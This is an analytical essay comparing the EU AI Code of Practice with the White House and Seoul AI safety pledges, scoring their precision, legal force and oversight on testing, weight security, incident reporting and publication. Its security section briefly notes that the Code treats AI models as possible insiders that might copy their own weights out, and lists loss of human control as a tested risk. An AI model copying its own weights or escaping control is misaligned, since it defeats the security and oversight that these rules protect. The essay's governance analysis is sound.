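# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice compared with the White House and Seoul pledges: precision, obligation and delegation

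## What are the three instruments, and how can their strength be scored?

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a set of commitments that developers of AI models can sign to show that they meet certain duties under the EU AI Act (the Act), the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 10 July 2025. Seven American firms had made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and sixteen firms from several continents had made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All three instruments deal with how a firm should test, secure and report on its most capable models. They differ in how precisely they describe these tasks, whether the law backs the commitments, and whether anyone outside the firm can check that it keeps them.

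### The White House and Seoul commitments

The Biden administration brokered the White House commitments (Fortune, 2023). On 21 July 2023, the White House announced that seven firms, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to eight commitments, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The text of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), is under 2,000 words long. It lists two commitments under safety, two under security and four under trust, each with a headline sentence followed by a paragraph or so of explanation. The administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the firms said they intended to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

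Eight more firms followed on 12 September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has a slightly longer preamble, which recognizes that firms' responsibilities depend on their role in developing AI.

The July text is loosely drafted, starting with its scope clause. Where a commitment concerns particular models, it covers only generative models that are more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. The text leaves unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the frontier moves with the industry. On the first reading, practically every flagship model since then is in scope. On the second, a firm that always trails the leader never has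 a model in scope.

The United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea, co-hosts of the AI Seoul Summit, sponsored the Seoul commitments and announced them on 21 May 2024 (*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). The sixteen firms included one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, a much wider group than the American companies that the White House had gathered. Four more firms had joined by February 2025, including Nvidia and two Chinese developers (MLex, 2025).

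The Seoul text is shorter still, at roughly 900 words. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its preamble reaffirms all eight of the White House practices in almost the same words. The new material follows in eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". Five paragraphs cover managing risk, one covers accountability inside the firm and two cover transparency. The central promise is that each firm would publish a safety framework (here a Framework), a written policy on how it assesses and limits the severe risks of its models, before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each Framework was to set out thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the firm reduced it. The firms said that their approaches might change as the science did, provided that they explained the changes in public.

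### The Code and the law behind it

The Code is hard to understand without the Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* defines, in the statute's words, as models that show significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many downstream products. The standard example is the kind of large language model behind a chatbot. Article 53 sets duties for all providers of these models, roughly the firms that put them on the EU market. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which in the Act means large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

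These statutory duties are broad, and the Code is meant to specify what a firm should do to meet them. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including the model providers themselves, academics, rightsholders and civil society organizations, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than firms that prove compliance in other ways.

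The Code's three chapters had separate authors. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for providers to document their models, and the Copyright chapter covers the policy on EU copyright law that the Act requires each provider to have. Both concern all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. It is the most comparable to the White House and Seoul texts, because those are mainly about safety. The chapter's cover names nine chairs and vice-chairs, led by Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake.

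That chapter alone is about ten times as long as the White House text. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues built it from numbered commitments. Each commitment lists the articles of the Act that it serves and a set of more detailed "measures". The commitments follow the steps of managing a risk. A signatory writes a Framework, identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and reduces them if they are not. It reports on all of this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models.

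The chapter concerns firms whose models carry systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it, which the Commission can do on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts (European Commission, *Article 51*). Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A developer can estimate the total before anyone has tested the model, which is a large part of the threshold's appeal.

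A provider may contest this presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The legislators called the number an initial threshold in the Act's preamble, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, and said it should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks of what models can do. Only a handful of companies made models in this class when the European Commission published *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

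The Seoul firms defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which, like the White House clause, compares a model with other firms' products. The Act instead uses a numerical threshold, and a provider whose model meets it has to argue for any exemption.

The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office could enforce them for new models from 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

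### Precision, obligation and delegation

It is tempting to sort the three instruments into two voluntary pledges and one piece of law, but the Code is voluntary too, and the label hides most of what separates them. A finer vocabulary comes from the study of treaties. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, set out to describe how law-like an arrangement is, a quality that they call legalization, and they split it into three components:

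- Obligation: how far law binds the parties to what they promised, so that others can judge their conduct by legal rules and in legal argument.
- Precision: how far the rules define, without ambiguity, the conduct that they require, authorize or forbid.
- Delegation: how far the parties have handed power to outsiders, such as courts or agencies, to say what the rules mean, settle disputes over them and sometimes add new ones.

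All three are matters of degree, and they vary independently, so an arrangement can be high on one and low on the others. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any third party. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security and human rights in Europe, was moderately precise, but the states that adopted it made clear that it was not legally binding. The Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade". That phrase alone gives companies little guidance, but courts and agencies have had the power to interpret it and have built up detailed precedent.

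The antitrust case shows that the effect of a vague rule depends on who interprets it. If no third party has any authority, the party under the rule can read it however it wants, but if a strong agency oversees the rule, the vagueness adds to the agency's power. *The Concept of International Delegation*, an article on delegation alone, treats precision as a sign of high legalization that may also be a sign of low delegation, presumably because a rule that settles every case in advance leaves an outside body little to decide. The Code's requirement of a "state-of-the-art" Framework is vague in the way the Sherman Act's wording is, so its weight depends heavily on who decides what the state of the art is.

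Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalization. If it were included, nobody could ask whether legalization increases compliance, which is the question to ask about the Code. They also left out how demanding the rules are, because a nonbinding declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty or a statute. They took no position on whether more legalization is better, since softer arrangements may suit parties whose interests differ.

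Their examples are mostly agreements between states, whereas the parties here are firms. Applying their framework to firms seems a tolerable stretch, because their definition of obligation covers "states or other actors" and their model of strong legalization is a domestic statute limiting pollution, which binds ordinary residents and companies.

### Depth

Legalization does not cover how demanding a promise is, so the comparison needs a separate term. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) use "depth" to mean the extent to which an agreement requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it.

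A road shows how far depth and legalization can come apart. Suppose that drivers on some stretch normally go at 50 miles per hour. A legal limit of 55, with police to enforce it, is precise and binding and has a third party behind it, and it changes nobody's speed. Now suppose that the same drivers merely promise their neighbours to "drive slowly", and take that to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed. The promise is vague, it has no legal force and no one enforces it, and traffic slows to 40. (The numbers come from a footnote in which Abbott and colleagues warn that a precise rule need not constrain more than a general one; the police and the neighbours are additions.)

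A treaty can be binding and precise yet require little change in behavior. Abbott and colleagues class the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as high on both obligation and precision. Downs and colleagues cite economists who concluded that it mostly required cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and add that most of the cuts came before ratification.

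Downs and colleagues were arguing more broadly against the "managerial" school, scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement. These scholars attributed breaches mainly to ambiguous texts, limited capacity and social or economic change, so they recommended clearer dispute procedures, technical help and transparency. Downs and colleagues accepted that states usually comply but rejected the conclusion the school drew from this, because states choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones they can keep without much trouble. Similarly, a school orchestra whose rehearsals have been cut may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music.

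They backed this with a model of a tariff treaty between two states. In any period a state can cheat, which brings a quick gain, and the other state then answers by suspending the treaty for a number of periods. Write g for the one-off gain from cheating, b for what a state gets in each period from mutual compliance as against no treaty, δ for the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one, and T for the length of the punishment. The treaty holds only if

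g ≤ b × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

As the treaty gets deeper, both g and b grow, but g grows faster, so T has to increase. If tariffs start at 100 percent and δ is 0.95, a treaty that cuts them by 5 percent needs a punishment of only two periods. Even a permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

How much of this applies to AI firms depends on what they promise. A developer can easily promise tests it would run before a launch anyway, and it has little temptation to cheat. It has more temptation to break a promise to hold back a finished and profitable AI system, and the enforcement model would predict trouble there without some form of punishment. The managerial view would favor a clearer text and more openness instead. The Code offers both more text and an enforcer, which makes it harder to tell the two theories apart.

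The evidence from treaties is suggestive but not decisive. Downs and colleagues point out that enforcement grew stronger in world trade and European integration as cooperation deepened. They also acknowledge that some arms treaties from the end of the Cold War appear deep but had no enforcement provisions, although the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to know what would have happened without the treaties. They concede that their measure of depth is crude, because it requires estimating what the parties would otherwise have done. They suggest using the situation at signing as the baseline, or projecting the earlier trend forward.

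### The scale

Abbott and colleagues warn that none of their dimensions can be fully measured, and they give ranked lists of indicators instead of numbers. The scale below condenses those lists into four steps for each dimension. It was adapted for this comparison and is not established in the literature, and someone else could reasonably set the boundaries between steps differently.

| Score | Precision | Obligation | Delegation |
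| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | An aim only | The parties disclaim any intent to be bound | No third party has a role |
| 1 | A named action | A public promise | A third party receives information or gives advice |
| 2 | An action with its timing, recipient or content | Voluntary adherence with legal consequences | A third party can demand information or investigate |
| 3 | An action with all of these, so that an outsider could decide most cases | A binding duty | A third party can find a breach and punish it |

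On precision, a firm's promise to be open about the risks of its models scores 0 because it states only an aim. A text that says nothing on a subject also scores 0. "We will publish a safety report" scores 1 because it names an action, and "we will publish a safety report before each release" scores 2. To score 3, the firm would have to state when the report appears, who gets it and what it contains, in enough detail that an outsider reading the report could usually tell whether the firm had kept its promise.

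The steps for obligation differ most from the original scale by Abbott and colleagues, which has no level for a document that a party is free to ignore but that has legal consequences once the party adopts it. The scale used here gives such documents, including the Code, a 2. A text scores 0 only if it states that the parties do not intend to be legally bound; the word "voluntary" is not enough. For delegation, the scale combines two of their lists, one on settling disputes and one on making and implementing rules. As a result, a power to write new rules earns no points of its own.

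Precision gets a separate score on each of five subjects, because one document can be exact about one thing and hazy about another:

- model testing, before and after release;
- the decision not to proceed, meaning the conditions under which a firm will hold back or withdraw a model;
- security of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with a copy can use to run the model;
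- incident reporting, when something has gone seriously wrong;
- publication, or what the firm tells the public.

Obligation and delegation apply to an instrument as a whole, and on these the Code gets two scores, one for the text alone and one with the Act behind it. The text alone is voluntary, and providers can show compliance by other appropriate methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But Article 55 of the Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code, and the Act gives the AI Office its enforcement powers. The first score alone would make the Code look like a much longer version of the Seoul text, while the second alone would credit it with duties that firms would owe even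 if nobody had drafted it. The White House and Seoul commitments get one score each, since neither has a statute like the Act behind it.

The scores cannot meaningfully be added together, because a 3 for precision does not offset a 0 for delegation. Abbott and colleagues gave obligation the most weight in their own ranking and precision the least, but they asked readers to treat the order as indicative.

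## How precisely does each text say what a firm must do?

The Code is the most precise of the three texts on model testing, security and incident reporting. It scores no higher than the Seoul commitments on the decision not to proceed, and it scores lowest of the three on publication.

| Subject | White House | Seoul | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Decision not to proceed | 0 (absent) | 2 | 2 |
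| Security of model weights | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Incident reporting | 0 (absent) | 0 (absent) | 3 |
| Publication | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The White House scores assume the wider reading of its scope clause, on which the commitments cover practically every flagship model since July 2023.

### Model testing

The firms in the White House agreement promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to draw dangerous behavior out of it, for "all major public releases of new models within scope". They agreed to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; tool use, including control of physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. Some of the red-teaming must be external, but, as Fortune noted at the time, the commitments do not specify who will audit the technology. They set no date for the tests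 or standard for passing them, and do not require a firm to retest a model once it is on sale. The list of areas earns a 2.

The Seoul text also scores 2, as it is more precise about timing but less precise about content. In AGORA's copy, firms undertake to assess risks before they deploy a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The text mentions "severe and novel threats" but doesn't list which dangers to test for, and firms should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".

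CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, requires a signatory to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The assessment must always cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Testers must be at least as good at bringing out a dangerous ability as the attackers in the firm's own risk scenarios. They must also have enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

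Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, but Appendix 3.5 has two exceptions. One applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, which means, among other things, that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. A new flagship will usually beat its predecessors on benchmarks, so this exception should mostly help with smaller models. Oddly, a model released before the Code came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the firm knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

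A firm can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. Without outside evaluators, the firm has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

After release, Measure 3.5 requires the firm to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The firm may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow ground rules such as leaving confidential user data alone. It may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer wait is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

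The firm must send the AI Office a Model Report containing its results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market (Measure 7.7). The firm can take up to 15 business days longer, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the firm sends an interim report without delay, including its justification for going ahead. For its most capable models, the firm must update the report at least every six months (Measure 7.6). It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe for every risk the firm has identified.

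The Code specifies the timing, recipient and contents, so it gets a 3. This is the least certain of its three 3s, because how good the tests must be depends on the phrase "state of the art".

### The decision not to proceed

The White House commitments do not oblige a firm to hold a model back. The preamble gives companies a duty to make sure products are safe before launch, but that is only an aim. A firm could find in testing that its model helps people make weapons, report the result and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight numbered commitments.

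The Seoul firms went much further. Besides setting risk thresholds in their Frameworks, they promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In the UK government's announcement, Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, welcomed the agreement by many parties to set out "red lines". However, each firm sets its own thresholds. It has to explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and an assessor should be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The promise scores a 2 because it specifies an action and the condition that triggers it.

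Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, it must first take appropriate measures. It must keep the model off the market, restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary", and it must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

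The firm also writes its own test of whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 has each signatory define "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The firm adds a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that understate a model's abilities or safeguards that users get around. It must also justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. But the Code does not set the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

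Suppose two firms are worried about biological weapons. One decides not to release any model that helps biology students complete more than half the steps of a certain laboratory protocol. The other withholds only models that can guide a complete beginner through the whole process of making a known pathogen. Both tiers are measurable and both firms can write a justification, yet one firm might have to withhold a model that the other could release. An outsider who has read a firm's Framework can check whether the firm kept to its own limit, but the Code sets no common limit to check it against.

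Such a check also needs the firm's line to be clear, and so far firms have often drawn theirs vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the Frameworks that twelve developers published after Seoul. Their commitments were vague enough that it was hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI had not included how it defined its thresholds. In another firm's Framework, the misuse thresholds described dangerous capabilities only in qualitative terms, and the firm gave no details of the "ongoing analysis" behind them.

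The Code requires measurable tiers and a written justification, which should improve on this and makes its score of 2 stronger than Seoul's 2. To score a 3, the Code would have to set at least part of the threshold itself.

### Security of model weights

The White House text is fairly concrete on security. Firms promised to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it, to run an insider threat detection program that matches the protection of their most valuable trade secrets, and to store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". It scores 2. The Seoul text repeats the headline about investing in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards but omits the 2023 paragraph explaining it. It adds that firms should explain how they will identify and implement mitigations, with "robust security controls" for weights as an example. It scores 1, so the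 later pledge is less precise than the earlier one on this subject.

Under the Code, each signatory sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers that its defenses should stop. The goal has to cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any "other expected threat actors". The glossary defines the non-state outsiders as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. The definition of insiders includes AI models, since a model might try to copy its own weights to an outside system.

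Appendix 4 then lists security objectives, each with a measure to achieve it. Firms must keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in transit with at least 256-bit security, check at least every six months which people and software are authorized to access them, and run background checks on staff who might gain access. A firm may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in its Model Report. Commitment 6, on security, does not apply to a model that is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

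The definition of the outside attacker is the best drafting in the chapter. It fixes a head count and a budget but not the tools, so the required level of defense should rise as hacking tools get better and cheaper. But it covers only non-state groups. A firm has to defend against a foreign intelligence service only if that counts as an "expected" attacker, which the firm largely decides for itself when it writes its goal. The minimum is exact enough to score a 3, even though the level of protection above it is not specified.

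### Incident reporting

Neither pledge has a clause on reporting serious incidents, so both score 0. The White House firms agreed to set up or join a forum that "can facilitate" sharing information on matters such as attempts to get around safeguards, and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses to the firm. The Seoul firms repeated both points in brief. They also promised to share details with their home governments "as appropriate", but only about how they carry out their commitments.

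The Code's Measure 9.3 sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Each deadline runs from when the firm becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the duty to report.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
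| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Suppose criminals use a signatory's model to break into a payroll company and copy its clients' files. On 3 March, the signatory receives logs from the payroll company showing that the model wrote the attack code. It has until 8 March to send the AI Office a first report. The report must give the dates of the breach, a description of the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, what the signatory is doing in response and any recommendations for the authorities. The signatory records anything it does not yet know and can leave the root-cause analysis until later.

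If the incident is still unresolved, the firm must submit an intermediate report by 5 April, four weeks after the first, and another every four weeks after that. An incident is resolved once the firm has taken measures to repair the harm, where it can, and to deal with the systemic risk. If that happens on 20 April, the final report, including the root cause, is due within 60 days, by 19 June. The firm must keep its records for at least five years. If the intruders had also done serious and irreversible damage to the running of a power grid, the first report would have been due on 5 March.

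The White House and Seoul commitments do not require the developer to do anything on any of these dates. It might raise the attack in an industry forum or mention it to its home government. It might also stay silent until June, and it would be hard to identify a promise it had broken.

The Code's deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", and the law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered. The Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not name cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary does not define a serious one, so a firm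 could argue that the copying of payroll files in the example falls short. But once an incident clearly qualifies, anyone with the correspondence can tell from the dates whether the report was late, so the Code gets a 3.

### Publication

The firms in the White House agreement promised to publish a report for every significant new public release in scope. The report should cover the safety evaluations (to the extent that publishing them is responsible), significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They set no deadline, which keeps the score at 2.

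The Seoul firms' promise to publish a Framework before the summit in France specifies a deadline, an audience and, in effect, what the Framework must cover. That promise alone would deserve a 3, but for individual models the Seoul text only repeats the White House headline about publicly reporting capabilities and limitations. Firms may also withhold information on how they carry out their commitments if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The subject as a whole therefore gets a 2.

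Under the Code, signatories commit to giving the AI Office much more information than they give the public. Measure 10.2 has them publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer, and there is no deadline for publication.

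The clause gets a 1 because its opening condition makes it unclear whether a firm has to publish anything. A signatory that releases a model, sends a full report to Brussels and publishes nothing could argue that publication would not have helped to assess or reduce any systemic risk, and the text gives no criterion for deciding whether that is true. The 2023 pledge, though loose, at least required a report for each significant release. A more generous scorer would give the clause a 2 because it lists some of what a firm would publish, including high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safeguards.

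### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

The Code combines exact numbers with many elastic terms. Safety mitigations have to be "appropriate", Frameworks "state-of-the-art", and evaluations "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines the "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best methods at the time. The firms that the chapter covers therefore help set the standard that applies to them. If they all neglected some kind of test, best practice would not include it, and a critic would have to show that the forefront of research did.

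To check for biological risk, one firm might give its model a set of exam questions, while another might run a controlled study of how much the model helps untrained people. The Code lists both methods as examples. Two competent specialists could disagree about whether the exam alone is "state of the art" for a given model, and the answer may change within a year. The score of 3 for testing therefore rests on the Code's procedural rules. An outsider with the Model Report can see whether the firm tested for all four named risks before launch, brought in outside evaluators or documented a search for them, and supplied the samples, but would find it harder to judge how good the tests were.

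Two provisions prevent a firm from simply calling its method appropriate. In the recitals, Samwald and colleagues state that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless the firm can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. Measure 10.1 requires a firm to keep a record of why it chose a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, so that the AI Office can ask for it.

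The drafters chose this style deliberately. They wrote in the recitals that AI develops so fast that "purposive interpretation" is needed to keep the chapter effective and future-proof. A reader should therefore settle doubts by asking what would serve the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. In the principles printed with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters sought to balance measures specific enough for providers to understand clearly how to meet them with the flexibility to update quickly. One way they did this was to refer to sources that change over time, such as incident databases and technical standards.

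For testing, this is a good argument. If the Code had listed particular benchmarks in July 2025, a firm could have complied by running them long after they were outdated. A fixed capability threshold for biological risk might have aged just as badly, because the methods for measuring that risk are unsettled.

The argument is much weaker for publication, because progress in AI does not make it harder to post a summary within five days of a launch, or to state that every new flagship needs one. The incident deadlines show that the drafters were willing to set fixed numbers for administrative duties.

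### What changed between the drafts

The Code's second draft, which was open for comment until 15 January 2025, committed signatories "at a minimum" to publishing their Frameworks and their Model Reports or similar documents, with redactions. It also proposed key performance indicators, concrete tests of whether a firm had met a commitment. Under these, firms would publish an updated Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and a Model Report within five days of the model's release. The chairs described the indicators as preliminary. They also recorded that providers had objected to the first draft, saying that publishing Model Reports was overly burdensome and went beyond the Act.

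The third draft, in March, had no indicators, and the chairs told readers not to expect any in the final version. They wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. By July, the minimum duty to publish had become a duty to publish summaries where necessary. The drafts became steadily less precise on this subject, as the providers had asked.

The incident-reporting rules, by contrast, became more precise. Under the second draft, firms would report serious incidents "without undue delay", judging what that meant from the seriousness of the incident, whether it was still going on and whether anyone outside could respond to it. They would keep the records for at least 12 months. The final text replaced this judgment with the limits of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days, added the four-week and 60-day reports, and extended the retention period to five years.

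The deadline for Model Reports became both more exact and more lenient between the second draft and the final text. The second draft made the report due when the model went on the market, because providers had worried that an earlier deadline would look like a requirement for approval. But it encouraged firms to share the report two weeks before that. The final text kept the deadline, dropped the encouragement, and allowed firms to delay the full report by up to 15 business days if they act in good faith and provide an interim report.

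## What happens in law if a firm breaks its promise?

A firm that breaks a White House or Seoul commitment faces no legal penalty under the pledge itself. The Code itself carries no penalty either, but conduct that breaks it will often break the AI Act too, and the European Commission can fine a firm for breaking the Act.

### The legal status of the two pledges

In the July 2023 text reprinted in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the firms in the White House agreement called their commitments "voluntary" and presented them as a step towards "a generative AI legal and policy regime". They wrote only that they "intend" to keep the commitments until similar regulations come into force, which is weaker than promising to, and they named nobody to decide when that had happened.

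By 2026, a firm that wanted to be free of the White House commitments could argue that regulation had already ended them. The clause does not specify American regulations, and the EU AI Act now covers testing, security and incident reporting. California also has its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which OpenAI (2026) listed alongside the Code among "emerging legal requirements". The counterargument is that the drafters probably had federal rules in mind. The White House said at the time that it was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). OpenAI has also argued that the United States needs mandatory national regulation, because the prospect of AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

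It can also be hard to tell whether a commitment applied. The July text covers models more powerful than the industry frontier. In the version that eight more firms accepted in September 2023, the commitments on particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the same company's most advanced model. Suppose a small developer releases its best model yet, which is still well behind GPT-4. The September clause requires it to red-team the model and, if the release is significant, publish a report, while the July clause requires neither. But the September clause also lets a firm release any number of models slightly weaker than its flagship without bringing them into scope.

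The Seoul firms also called their commitments "voluntary", although they used the firmer verb "undertake". In AGORA's copy, the commitments cover only frontier models and have no end date. Their most important limit is the clause that lets firms' approaches "evolve", including how a firm sets its risk thresholds and what it does when a model reaches one. A firm can therefore raise a threshold, publish its reasons and still comply with the text. To break the pledge outright, it would have to do something more blatant, such as never publishing a Framework or releasing a model it knows is over its own threshold.

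Neither pledge gives a court or regulator a role if a firm breaks its promise. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the announcement, noted that the White House commitments lacked detail on who would hold the companies accountable.

### American consumer-protection law

The legal route most often proposed is American consumer-protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their own published privacy policies. A safety pledge is also a public statement about how a company behaves, so in principle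 the same reasoning applies.

The strength of an FTC case would depend on what the company told its customers. If a developer's website says that outside experts test every major release, but the developer sells a flagship model that no outsider has tested, a hospital that chose the model partly for that testing has a grievance, and the FTC would have a plausible case. The case would be harder if the developer had merely joined the White House commitments in 2023 and never mentioned outside testing to customers, because the FTC would have to argue that a pledge to the government was likely to affect what people bought. For some commitments, it would also have to show that the firm's conduct fell short of wording as loose as an "appropriately secure environment".

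Even a successful case would have limited effect. Under Section 5, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order against the practice and seek penalties if the company violates that order. The company can also avoid future liability by changing its public statements rather than its conduct. For example, a developer that announces it no longer uses outside testers is not deceiving anyone from then on.

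No published FTC order or court ruling appears to be based on a broken White House or Seoul commitment, so the theory is untested for these pledges. It would also be less useful against the wider Seoul group, because some of them do little business with American consumers.

### How the Act supports the Code

The Code builds on duties that already bind providers. Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

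Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider can rely on a code of practice to prove that it has met these duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. No such standard exists yet for these duties. A provider that does not adhere to an approved code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

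Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes, may invite providers to sign them, and aims to ensure that signatories report to it regularly on how they are carrying out their commitments. The legislators did not make entirely clear what counts as approving a code. The Commission settled on an assessment that the code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55. It published the results for this Code on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties in those articles began to apply.

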